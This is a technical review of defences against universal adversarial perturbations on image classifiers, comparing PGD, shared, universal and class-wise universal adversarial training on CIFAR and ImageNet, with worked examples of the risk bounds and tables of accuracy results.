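For any given bound, expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk. The first inequality holds because the attacker can choose δ = 0, which gives the expected risk, and would choose another δ only if it raised the risk. The second holds because an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can also use the same one on every image.

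The gaps can be large. Suppose there are two images, and the attacker has two perturbations, a and b, each of which fools the classifier on one image only. Count an error as a loss of 1 and a correct label as 0:

| | No perturbation | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected risk is 0. A universal attacker must use the same pattern, a or b, on both images, so the universal risk is 0.5. An image-specific attacker uses a on the first image and b on the second, so the adversarial risk is 1. With 1,000 images and 1,000 patterns that each fool a different image, the universal risk would be 0.001 and the adversarial risk would still be 1.

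Given this ordering, a network that keeps 75% accuracy against the worst pattern for each image keeps at least 75% against any universal perturbation at the same bound. In practice, accuracy is measured with a particular attack, and a stronger image-specific attack might lower it. The next two sections report how PGD-trained networks perform when attacked directly with universal perturbations.

The example also shows why this training does more than a universal defence requires. PGD training has to remove the weakness to a on the first image and the weakness to b on the second, even if no other image shares either weakness. A universal attacker gains almost nothing from a weakness confined to one image, but removing it still uses network capacity and may reduce clean accuracy.

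### The weight between adversarial and expected risk

To limit that cost, a defender can train on a mixture of perturbed and unaltered images. Mummadi and colleagues write the objective with a weight σ between 0 and 1:

σ · adversarial risk + (1 − σ) · expected risk

With σ = 0, this is ordinary training, which minimises the expected risk. The expected risk is a lower bound on the universal risk, so a network can make it very low and remain vulnerable to universal perturbations. With σ = 1, it is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, which minimises an upper bound, so reducing that bound also limits the universal risk.

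When σ is strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the universal risk. In the example of two images, the adversarial risk is 1 and the expected risk is 0, so the mixture equals σ. The universal risk is 0.5, which is above the mixture when σ = 0.3 and below it when σ = 0.7. Tuning σ trades clean accuracy against image-specific robustness, and its effect on universal robustness has to be measured. The weight β in TRADES has a similar purpose, but TRADES compares the perturbed prediction with the unperturbed one, while both terms of the mixture use the correct label.

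### The limit on large images

The guarantee holds only up to the bound at which the network resists image-specific attacks. Tests of universal attacks on ImageNet usually use ε = 10, the bound of the original 2016 experiments. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks ImageNet models at ε = 4, so developers have little reason to train for a much larger bound. A good score at ε = 4 therefore does not guarantee that a model resists universal perturbations at ε = 10.

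Robustness can fall quickly beyond the training bound. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Its accuracy was 65.51% at ε = 4 and 36.57% at ε = 8. These attacks were image-specific. A universal perturbation at ε = 8 would probably do less damage, but the ordering of the risks doesn't determine how much less.

Training at a larger bound would extend the guarantee but lower accuracy on clean images. In the same experiments, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.09% with ordinary training, 88.51% with adversarial training at ε = 4 and 84.07% at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the corresponding figures were 75.42%, 61.08% and 55.62%.

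### The clean-accuracy cost in 2026

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without giving the accuracy an ordinary model would achieve. In July 2026 Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The study subtracted a published accuracy for ordinary models from each robust model's published clean accuracy on the same dataset.

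The reference was in turn the best ordinary model on the Papers with Code leaderboard, the median model there, and an ordinary model with the same architecture as the robust one. For some CIFAR-10 models no figure existed for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a close relative. The mean results under the ℓ∞ norm were:

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | ImageNet, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robust models | 98 | 30 |
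| Clean accuracy | 87.49% | 73.12% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Loss against the best ordinary model | 12.01 points | 17.88 points |
| Loss against the median ordinary model | 11.41 points | 9.48 points |
| Loss against the same or a related architecture | 7.59 points | 8.52 points |
| Loss against exactly the same architecture | 7.92 points | 8.52 points |

The two leaderboard figures for ImageNet use the same robust models and differ by 8.4 points only because the best ordinary model scores 91.0% and the median one scores 82.6%. On CIFAR-10, the best and median ordinary models are 0.6 points apart, so the choice between them hardly matters.

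The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone who could deploy the best available classifier loses about 18 points of accuracy on ImageNet by choosing a typical robust one, but much of that loss comes from differences in architecture, size and training data rather than the defence. Comparing classifiers with the same architecture comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training, and shows a loss of about 8 points on both datasets. The wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points in 2017, so later work has achieved much more robustness with a similar average loss.

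Even this comparison may understate the drop in accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary models trained with an older recipe, although better recipes exist for some of the same architectures. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also used extra training data, which may have offset part of the drop. Results also varied widely around the averages. On ImageNet, the change within one architecture ranged from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39.

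The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, so the average over all years overstates how much clean accuracy a recent model loses. The most robust model, a Swin-L transformer, has an accuracy of 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack at ε = 4.

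### Attempts to reduce the cost

Wang and colleagues looked for training perturbations that lower clean accuracy without adding robustness. They focused on images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can get misclassified using a tenth of the usual perturbation bound. Changing the size of the training perturbations on these images affected clean accuracy but had almost no effect on final robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller perturbations on such images. It also adds a loss term computed from two altered copies of each image, for example two different crops. RAAT perturbs both copies, blends them, and penalises the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unperturbed copies.

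RAAT improves only slightly on PGD training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, so RAAT recovered less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost through PGD training.

Hou and Liu instead built a network that takes the expected attack bound as a second input and uses it to rescale the signals in its internal layers. They trained one such ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at bounds from 0 to 8. Its accuracy was 93.85% on clean images with the bound input set to 0, and 45.16% under PGD at ε = 8 with the bound input set to 8. A network trained only at ε = 8 scored 84.07% on clean images and 43.10% under PGD.

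However, a defender rarely knows whether an image carries a perturbation. Clean accuracy was 87.44% with the input fixed at 8, about 3 points higher than for the network trained at ε = 8. When the input was left at 0, an attack at ε = 8 cut accuracy to 11.68%. The method also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. There, a wide network given the correct input kept 21.82% accuracy at ε = 8, while one trained only at that bound kept 39.61%.

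The main experiments in both papers use only image-specific attacks. A universal perturbation can't lower accuracy more than the worst separate perturbations for each image at the same bound, so the measured accuracies still estimate the minimum accuracy each network would keep against a universal perturbation at that bound, provided the input to Hou and Liu's network stays at the setting tested. Neither paper shows whether the methods would reduce the drawbacks of resisting universal perturbations at ε = 10 on full-size ImageNet images.

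## Adversarial training with perturbations shared across a batch

Standard adversarial training prepares a network for a stronger attacker than a universal one, which lowers its clean accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training. A universal perturbation at ε = 8 reduced its accuracy only from 83.8% to 82.6%. The same architecture had a clean accuracy of 94.9% with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy far more than the attack did.

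Shared adversarial training, which Mummadi and colleagues introduced in 2018, is meant to recover some of this clean accuracy. It computes one perturbation for a group of images instead of one for each image. The training attack is then less able to exploit weaknesses specific to one image, and each training step takes no longer than before.

### One training step

The defender chooses a group size s, which Mummadi and colleagues call the sharedness. On CIFAR-10 they used batches of d = 128 images and group sizes of 1, 8 and 64.

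1. Split the batch into d/s groups of s images. With d = 128 and s = 64, this gives two groups.
2. Give each group a random starting pattern within the bound ε.
3. Add each group's pattern to all of its images, and compute the gradient of every image's loss with respect to its pixels.
4. Average the gradients within each group. Move the group's pattern by a fixed step in the direction of the average gradient's sign, then clip it to the bound.
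5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pattern has had four updates, each with a step size of 0.5ε.
6. Copy each group's final pattern to its s images, and update the network's weights using the correct labels.

As in standard adversarial training, the weight σ sets how much the perturbed images count relative to the original ones. If s = 1, each image is its own group and the method is standard adversarial training.

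The group size has almost no effect on computing time. Every image has to pass forwards and backwards through the network at each attack step, whether the batch has 128 perturbations or two, and averaging the gradients takes little computation.

Pérolat and colleagues had ruled out computing a universal perturbation for every batch because it takes too long. A shared perturbation is much easier to find because it only has to work on the s images in its group. It usually overfits to those images, especially when the group is small, so it is often a poor universal perturbation.

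### Why larger groups approach the universal risk

Training with groups of size s minimises the following risk:

group risk(s) = average over groups of [ max over ξ of (mean of L(x + ξ, y) over the s images in the group) ]

At s = 1 this equals the adversarial risk. Doubling s can lower the group risk but never raise it. To see why, merge two groups A and B, each with s images, and let ξ be the worst pattern for the merged group. The mean loss that ξ causes on the merged group is the average of the mean losses it causes on A and on B. An attacker who can choose a separate pattern for A could still choose ξ, so the worst pattern for A causes at least as much loss there as ξ does. The same holds for B. Two separate patterns therefore cause at least as much loss on average as one shared pattern. Applying this argument repeatedly gives a chain:

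adversarial risk = group risk(1) ≥ group risk(2) ≥ group risk(4) ≥ … ≥ group risk(d) ≥ universal risk

The last inequality holds for a similar reason. The attacker could use the worst universal perturbation on every batch, so a perturbation chosen to maximize the loss on one batch causes at least as much loss on that batch as the universal one.

Mummadi and colleagues assume in their proof that each larger group is the union of two smaller ones. They also assume that the attack finds nearly the worst pattern for every group, which four PGD steps may not achieve.

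For example, suppose there are four images and four perturbations, and each perturbation fools the classifier on a different image. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label.

| Group size s | Number of groups | Images fooled in each group | Group risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

If these are the only images, the universal risk is also 0.25. If instead one of the perturbations fooled all four images, the group risk would be 1 at every group size. Larger groups therefore reduce the influence of weaknesses specific to single images, but not of weaknesses common to all the images, which are the ones a universal attacker can exploit.

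In practice each group is only a small sample of the possible images, and a perturbation fitted to it raises the loss more on those images than on others. The group risk therefore usually stays above the universal risk even when s equals the batch size. The gap narrows as groups grow, because the mean loss over a large random sample is closer to the mean over all images.

### Capping the loss

The gradients for the images in a group usually point in different directions, so the shared pattern cannot follow all of them. One image can dominate the pattern because its cross-entropy loss, −log p, has no upper limit. Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

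The invented example below compares two patterns on a group of four images, using a classifier with ten classes.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.000001 on one image, 0.9 on three | 0.05 on all four |
| Images misclassified | 1 | 4 |
| Mean loss without a cap | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| Mean loss with the cap | 0.48 | 1.61 |

Without a cap, the attack prefers pattern A, which fools only one image. Training on pattern A would teach the network little about patterns that fool many images. Mummadi and colleagues therefore have the attack maximise a capped loss:

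attack loss = min(L, −log 0.2)

The cap on each image's cross-entropy loss is about 1.61 (using natural logarithms), which corresponds to a probability of 0.2 for the correct class. Once one image's probability falls below 0.2, only the other images in the group affect the next update. With this cap, pattern B scores higher on the attack's objective.

With ten classes, a classifier can still label an image correctly when the correct class has a probability of 0.2, as long as every other class has a lower probability. A higher cap would make errors more certain, but would also let one image influence the pattern more.

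Targeted attacks don't need a cap. They minimise the loss for the chosen class, which can't fall below zero, so the gain from any one image is already limited. Mummadi and colleagues left the cap out of their targeted tests.

### Clean accuracy and universal robustness

Mummadi and colleagues started with an undefended ResNet20 with a clean accuracy of 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and a universal robustness, ε_uni(75%), of 14.9. They fine-tuned it for 65 epochs with each combination of nine training bounds from 2 to 26, four values of σ and three group sizes. They then computed new universal perturbations for each of the 108 defended networks.

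With s = 64, one network reached a robustness of 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy. Another reached 44.1, almost three times the original value, with a clean accuracy of 89.94%. The next table compares the group sizes at similar clean accuracies. Each entry is the highest robustness among networks with a clean accuracy within half a point of the figure on the left.

| Clean accuracy | s = 1 | s = 8 | s = 64 |
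|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 31.6 | 29.9 | 38.1 |
| 90% | 38.1 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
| 88% | 39.4 | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| 86% | 46.1 | 45.1 | 51.1 |
| 84% | 45.8 | 45.8 | 51.1 |

Sharing perturbations across groups of 64 images improved robustness over standard adversarial training by 4 to 6.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Groups of eight mostly gave no advantage, although Mummadi and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that increasing the group size helped a lot at first and made little further difference beyond 64.

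At 90% clean accuracy, standard adversarial training raised robustness from 14.9 to 38.1, and sharing perturbations across a batch added another 6. Most of the protection therefore came from recomputing the perturbations as the network changed, which both methods do.

Comparing networks trained with the same settings shows where the advantage of sharing comes from. With a training bound of 14 and σ = 0.9, the results were:

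| Group size s | Clean accuracy | Universal robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.35% | 58.3 |
| 8 | 84.25% | 45.8 |
| 64 | 89.32% | 43.3 |

At this bound, sharing made the network less robust but raised its clean accuracy by 13 points. The defender can give up part of this gain to train at a larger bound. To keep 90% clean accuracy, a network trained with s = 1 has to use a bound of about 4, while one trained with s = 64 can use 14.

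Mummadi and colleagues also tested the method on 200 ImageNet classes at full resolution, using a wide residual network and groups of 32. The undefended network had a clean accuracy of 77.57% and a robustness of 8.4. Training at a bound of 10 with σ = 1 about tripled robustness, to 25.64, but lowered clean accuracy to 72.74%. Training at a bound of 2 raised robustness to 14.9 and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.41%.

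Sharing had a less consistent advantage on ImageNet. The network trained with shared perturbations that had 72.74% clean accuracy was slightly better on both measures than the closest network from standard adversarial training, which had a clean accuracy of 71.84% and a robustness of 23.9. Near 75.5% clean accuracy, the two methods were about equal, with a robustness of 17.9 for standard adversarial training and 17.4 for sharing. Mummadi and colleagues claim an advantage only for clean accuracies between 67% and 74%.

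A robustness of 25.64 means that the attack needed a pattern much larger than ε = 10, the usual bound for universal attacks on ImageNet, to reach 75% errors. It does not give the network's accuracy at ε = 10, and people can clearly see patterns of the larger size. On CIFAR-10, the patterns needed to defeat the networks trained at the largest bounds completely hid the cat in a sample image, so a person could not have classified it either. Differences in robustness at that level have little practical meaning.

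The defended ImageNet networks, whether trained with standard or shared perturbations, also spread their errors over many more classes than the undefended one.

### Computing cost

On CIFAR-10, an epoch of shared adversarial training took 189 seconds, the same as standard adversarial training. The original defence of fine-tuning on stored perturbations took 3,118 seconds per epoch, and fictitious play took 3,840. Both slower defences also gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness. The ranking was the same when Mummadi and colleagues attacked the defended networks with iterative DeepFool at ε = 20 instead of stochastic PGD.

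The difference in time is partly due to the attack used in training. Mummadi and colleagues computed the perturbations for both older defences with iterative DeepFool, and Shafahi and colleagues report that gradient ascent is 13 times faster. The original version of fictitious play used gradient ascent, so it might have come closer to the 189 seconds.

Shared training still requires about five times as much computation as ordinary training when each weight update follows four attack steps. Benz and colleagues put the slowdown at 20 times, which would correspond to an attack with many more steps. Shafahi and colleagues object that computing a perturbation iteratively before every weight update limits how long a defender can practically train.

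### The loss of image-specific robustness

A perturbation shared across a batch is a weaker attack on each image than one made for that image, so a network trained on shared perturbations may be easier to fool with image-specific ones. Mummadi and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of the same false scene for every image, and succeeded if at least 95% of the pixel labels matched that scene.

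The two defended networks in the table performed about equally well on unaltered images. The table gives the smallest perturbation bound at which each kind of attack succeeded. The undefended network's figure for image-specific attacks is an estimate based on the reported fourfold increase from standard adversarial training.

| Training | Image-specific attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 3 | 19.9 |
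| Standard adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial training | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Compared with standard training, shared training almost doubled the bound needed for a universal attack and roughly halved the bound needed for an image-specific one. Shared training used groups of five images and a training bound of 30, while standard training used a bound of 8. The comparison therefore shows what each method can achieve with a similar loss of performance on unaltered images, rather than the effect of sharing alone.

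Mummadi and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the difference described in the first section. An image-specific perturbation can weaken structure already in the picture, but a universal one can't erase the contents of an unknown image, so it has to add stronger patterns from the target scene.

A shared perturbation falls between the two. The training attack uses all the images in the group, so with two images it might still weaken some edges in both. With 64 images it cannot erase different edges in each, so it can mostly only add structure. The network then learns to ignore added structure but gets little training on images whose own features have been weakened. Mummadi and colleagues support this explanation with pictures of perturbations for one street scene, but did not measure how much each perturbation added or erased.

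Accuracy under a strong image-specific attack still estimates a lower bound on accuracy under a universal attack. Because of the trade-off, though, this bound may be far below the actual accuracy after shared training, so the defender has to rely more on direct tests with universal perturbations.

### How the attack affects the measured robustness

Direct tests give only an upper bound on universal robustness, so a weak attack makes the network look stronger than it is.

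Some of the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that the attack missed perturbations that would have worked. With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, networks trained at bounds of 18, 22 and 26 had measured robustness of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. The network trained at 22 is unlikely to have been so much stronger than the other two. Differences of a few steps between group sizes may therefore be unreliable, although the advantage of sharing at s = 64 appears at several levels of clean accuracy.

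The attack's batch size may also matter. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) found that small batches give unstable gradients, while very large ones produce perturbations that work less well on new images. Mummadi and colleagues used batches of 16 images in their CIFAR-10 attack and 10,000 in their ImageNet attack, so both attacks may have been weaker than they could have been. The ImageNet attack also took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

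Metzen, who co-wrote the original paper, later tested shared training against stronger attacks in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021). These attacks used visible patches instead of faint perturbations. Each patch covered about 14% of a Tiny ImageNet picture, and the attacker could change the pixels inside it by any amount. The researchers attacked every defended network for 2,500 steps with many combinations of step size and momentum. Some attacks started from random pixels and others from part of a real image. One set restricted the patch to smooth, low-frequency patterns, and another reused patches found earlier in training.

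The network trained with shared patches had an accuracy of 58% on clean images but 6% under the strongest attack. Under the same attack, a network with standard adversarial training also had 6%, and an undefended network had 2%. When the attack started from random pixels, only a few of its settings greatly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with shared patches, so an evaluator who tried only one or two could easily have concluded that the defence worked.

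Metzen and colleagues suggest that the training attack was too weak. Shared training starts each pattern from random values and takes only a few steps, which may not be enough to find a strong one. The proof that group risk bounds universal risk assumes that the training attack comes close to the worst pattern, so it does not help if the attack is weak. Their own method, which starts the training attack from patches that it keeps improving throughout training, had 53% accuracy under the strongest attack. But they did not tune the step size for shared training extensively, so better settings might have improved its result.

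They also tried faint universal perturbations on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 20, but found no settings that made shared training stable. A network trained with standard adversarial training kept 33% accuracy when the attack started from random values and 21% under the strongest attack. Based on the 2018 results, they expected properly configured shared training to do slightly better than standard adversarial training.

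Universal attacks have continued to improve. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) slightly change the network's weights and the images before each update of the pattern, so that the network classifies the images more confidently. The pattern then has to overcome these stronger predictions.

At ε = 10, with 10,000 training images, the new attack changed an average of 95.9% of labels on five undefended ImageNet networks, compared with 95.0% for SGA and 82.5% for iterative DeepFool. The gain over earlier gradient attacks is therefore small when the attacker has many images. With only 500 training images, the new attack beat the best earlier method by an average of 12 percentage points. Repeating the 2018 measurements with the new attack would show whether it also finds smaller perturbations for networks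 trained with shared perturbations.

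## Adversarial training with one perturbation updated throughout training

Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2018 and published in final form in 2020, keeps a single perturbation for the whole training run and updates it once per batch. This avoids the repeated work of shared adversarial training, which starts each perturbation from random values, improves it for a few steps and discards it after one weight update.

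### The algorithm

The aim is to find weights w that minimise the universal risk itself:

min over w of [ max over δ of (average over (x, y) of L(w, x + δ, y)) ]

This min-max objective has a single perturbation δ for all images, rather than a separate one for each image as in standard adversarial training. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and add the current δ to all of them.
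2. Compute the mean loss against the correct labels, and update the weights to lower it.
3. Add the same δ to the same images again. Using the new weights, compute the gradient of the mean loss with respect to δ.
4. Move every pixel value of δ by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Keep δ for the next batch.

Each update to the perturbation builds on the earlier ones, whereas a single update from one batch would be a weak attack if it started from nothing. The weights change only slightly between batches, so a pattern that raised the loss on the last batch will probably raise it on the next. In their ImageNet experiment, Shafahi and colleagues trained for 90 epochs with 256 images per batch, which gave about 450,000 updates of the same perturbation. Fictitious play, by comparison, adds one new perturbation after every 5,000 or 10,000 weight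 updates.

The step size in this algorithm equals the bound ε, so each entry of δ can take only a few values. The table shows how one entry changes when it starts at 0 and ε = 8.

| Update | Value before | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | + | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | + | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | − | 0 | 0 |

An update moves the value from 0 to 8 or −8, and from 8 it either stays there or returns to 0. The value is therefore always −8, 0 or 8, and it needs two updates to go from one extreme to the other. Shafahi and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with attacks that used a step size of 1, so the same change would take 16 updates in those attacks.

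### Getting both updates from one backward pass

Universal adversarial training needs two forward and backward passes through the network per batch, one for the weights and one for δ. It therefore takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training and about a quarter as much as PGD training with seven attack steps.

The 2020 version of the paper adds a variant that halves the computation again, so training takes about as long as ordinary training. The backward pass that computes the gradients for the weights can continue to the pixels with almost no extra computation, which gives the gradient for δ. The variant therefore computes both gradients in one pass, then updates the weights and δ at the same time.

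The lower-compute version always adapts δ to a slightly older network, because it computes the gradient for δ from the weights before their update. The original algorithm computes this gradient from the updated weights, which the next batch will train.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one at ε = 8 with a new universal perturbation, computed by gradient ascent with full access to the network. The table gives the computation needed for training as a multiple of that needed for ordinary training.

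| Training | Approximate cost | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| PGD, one perturbation per image | 8 | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Universal training gave the highest accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 8 points for PGD training. The attack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by about 1 point, slightly less than it lowered the universally trained network's, but this didn't make up for the larger loss in clean accuracy. The low-compute network matched the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack with about an eighth of the training computation, and its clean accuracy was 6 points higher.

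A form of image-specific training that needs less computation did much worse. It uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a perturbation for each image in a single step, so it takes about as much computation as universal training. A network trained this way had an accuracy of 51.0% under universal attack.

### Results on ImageNet

PGD training was not a practical alternative on ImageNet at ε = 10, the usual bound for universal perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no ImageNet model could resist untargeted image-specific perturbations even at ε = 8. Resisting universal perturbations is easier, and they ran universal training at ε = 10 on AlexNet, a small network from 2012, with the same settings they used for ordinary training.

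| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

Universal training is useful on this dataset too, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6.9 points, more than on CIFAR-10. The attack then removed another 7.5 points. The version with only one backward pass had almost the same clean accuracy but lost 20 points under attack, so the second backward pass made a large difference to robustness on this dataset.

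The perturbation computed for the ordinary AlexNet had a clear geometric structure, while the one for the universally trained network had little. The low-cost network fell between the other two in both the structure of its perturbation and its accuracy under attack.

The paper also reports 74.43% for a universally trained ResNet-101, a much deeper network. It contrasts this with the 7.23% accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-101 under universal perturbations, which suggests that 74.43% is also accuracy under attack. However, the sentence reporting the figure does not specify this or include a clean accuracy for comparison. In the same paper, an ordinary ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, had a clean accuracy of 76.8%. If 74.43% is accuracy under attack, the defence worked far better on ResNet-101 than on AlexNet, but if it is clean accuracy, it gives no information about robustness.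 The AlexNet results are therefore the safer evidence for ImageNet.

### Protection against image-specific attacks

Universally trained networks remain mostly vulnerable to image-specific perturbations. Under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8, the universally trained CIFAR-10 network was 17.21% accurate, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network and 0.0% for both the ordinary and FGSM-trained networks. The partial protection is a little surprising, because training never used a perturbation made for a single image. It is still too weak to rely on against an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each image.

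The universally trained network was more accurate when the attacker had no access to it and had to compute the image-specific perturbations on another network. Its accuracy was 90.0% against perturbations computed on an ordinary network, compared with 84.1% for the PGD-trained network. Perturbations computed on the PGD-trained network reduced the universally trained network's accuracy to 70.4%.

Universal training can also help an attacker. Shafahi and colleagues found that image-specific perturbations computed on the universally trained network transferred unusually well to an ordinary network, cutting its accuracy to 22.0%, while perturbations computed on the PGD-trained network left it at 77.4%. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights could therefore universally train a substitute network and compute the perturbations on it.

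The savings in computation over image-specific training have since become smaller. *Alternating Optimization* (Xu, 2019) describes free adversarial training, which also gets the gradients for the weights and the pixels from one backward pass. It keeps a separate perturbation for each image in the batch and trains on the same batch several times in a row so that each perturbation can improve. It runs for proportionally fewer epochs, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. With eight repetitions, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% under 20-step PGD, about the same as PGD training.

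A defender with little computing time can therefore choose either method. Updating one universal perturbation throughout training keeps about 7.5 points more clean accuracy, while free adversarial training protects much better against image-specific attacks. Their accuracy under a universal attack would probably be similar, because free training closely matches PGD training on the other two measures, and the PGD-trained network also scored 86.1% under a universal attack.

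### Whether one perturbation can keep up with the weights

In 2018, Mummadi and colleagues objected that a perturbation that changes a little at a time might not keep up with changes in the network's weights, but they did not test this. If it does not keep up, the network trains on a pattern that exploits weaknesses the network no longer has, and the result would resemble fine-tuning on stored perturbations.

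The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence that the perturbation in the original algorithm did not fall far behind the changing weights. In the test, a new perturbation computed for the final weights lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. If the training perturbation had fallen far behind, the model would have been more vulnerable to the new one.

The large step probably helps, since the whole pattern can reverse within two batches. Shafahi and colleagues also tried moving δ by a small multiple of the gradient itself. To measure the strength of the training attack, they compared accuracy on each batch before and after updating δ. With the small steps they saw no difference, and the finished network was relatively vulnerable to universal perturbations. The full sign step produced the largest difference of the three rules they tried, so a perturbation that changes too slowly seems to be a problem.

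The third rule updated δ with the Adam optimiser. The resulting network had 94.3% clean accuracy and 91.6% accuracy under universal attack, almost the same as with the sign step. Under image-specific PGD, it kept only 2.57% accuracy, compared with 17.21% for the sign step. The choice of rule therefore matters more for the incidental protection against image-specific attacks than for the intended protection against universal ones.

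The version that uses less compute differs from the original only in that it updates δ using weights that are one update older, so comparing the two roughly tests how much a small delay matters. The change lowered accuracy under attack by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 points on ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by no more than about 1 point. This suggests that training with a single perturbation is sensitive to delay, especially on ImageNet, the harder dataset. The comparison is not conclusive, because the paper gives one figure for each setting and updating δ and the weights at the same time may also make training less stable in other ways.

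### One perturbation for each class

Benz and colleagues identified a different weakness in 2021: a single universal perturbation does not affect all classes equally. They computed one at ε = 8 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy for every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, many classes kept high accuracy under attack.

They had expected some imbalance, because universal perturbations tend to contain features of one dominant class. If a pattern makes the network classify most pictures as birds, pictures of birds will still get the right label. A network trained on this pattern therefore gets few perturbed pictures of birds that are hard to classify. It also trains on only one direction of perturbation at a time.

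Benz and colleagues then computed a separate perturbation for each class, using only images of that class. On both datasets, these perturbations reduced the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy much more evenly across classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to around 10% or below for every class. An attacker cannot normally use these perturbations, because choosing the right one for a new image requires knowing its correct class. But a defender knows the labels of the training images and can therefore still train with the perturbations.

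Class-wise universal training keeps one perturbation per class, each starting at zero.

1. Draw a batch and sort its images by their correct class.
2. Add each class's perturbation to the images of that class.
3. Compute the mean loss over the batch, and use one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for all the perturbations.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it.
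5. Clip the perturbations to the bound and keep them for the next batch.

The method uses one backward pass, as in the low-cost version, so its cost is also close to that of ordinary training. It prepares the network for an attacker whose strength lies between the universal and the image-specific one:

universal risk ≤ class-wise risk ≤ adversarial risk

Both inequalities hold because an attacker who can choose more patterns can still use the same one throughout. Shared adversarial training also minimises a risk between these two limits, but it forms its groups without regard to class.

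### Results of class-wise training

Because the original code was not public, Benz and colleagues wrote their own implementation of universal training for comparison. They attacked the networks with DF-UAP at ε = 8. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under universal attack. The wide network is a WRN-28-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide network | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, wide network |
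|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% / 20.9% | 96.2% / 20.2% | 76.5% / 6.6% | 81.9% / 5.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% / 82.6% | 86.8% / 86.1% | 56.2% / 54.7% | 60.5% / 59.8% |
| Universal | 93.7% / 88.5% | 94.4% / 89.8% | 69.7% / 66.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% |
| Class-wise universal | 93.6% / 93.0% | 94.9% / 94.8% | 70.3% / 68.2% | 77.1% / 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10, class-wise training almost eliminated the effect of the attack. The wide network lost 0.1 points under attack, compared with 4.6 points for universal training with a single pattern. If delay were the main reason for the remaining vulnerability, class-wise training should have had the same problem, because each class's perturbation changes at most once per batch and its gradient comes from weights that are one update old, as in the low-cost version. The lack of variety in a single pattern is a better explanation, at least on CIFAR-10.

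The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, where class-wise training reduced the loss under attack by only about a quarter. This may be because a batch of 128 contains about 13 images from each CIFAR-10 class but on average only 1.3 from each CIFAR-100 class. With so few, each update fits the peculiarities of one or two images, and a class missing from the batch gets no useful update.

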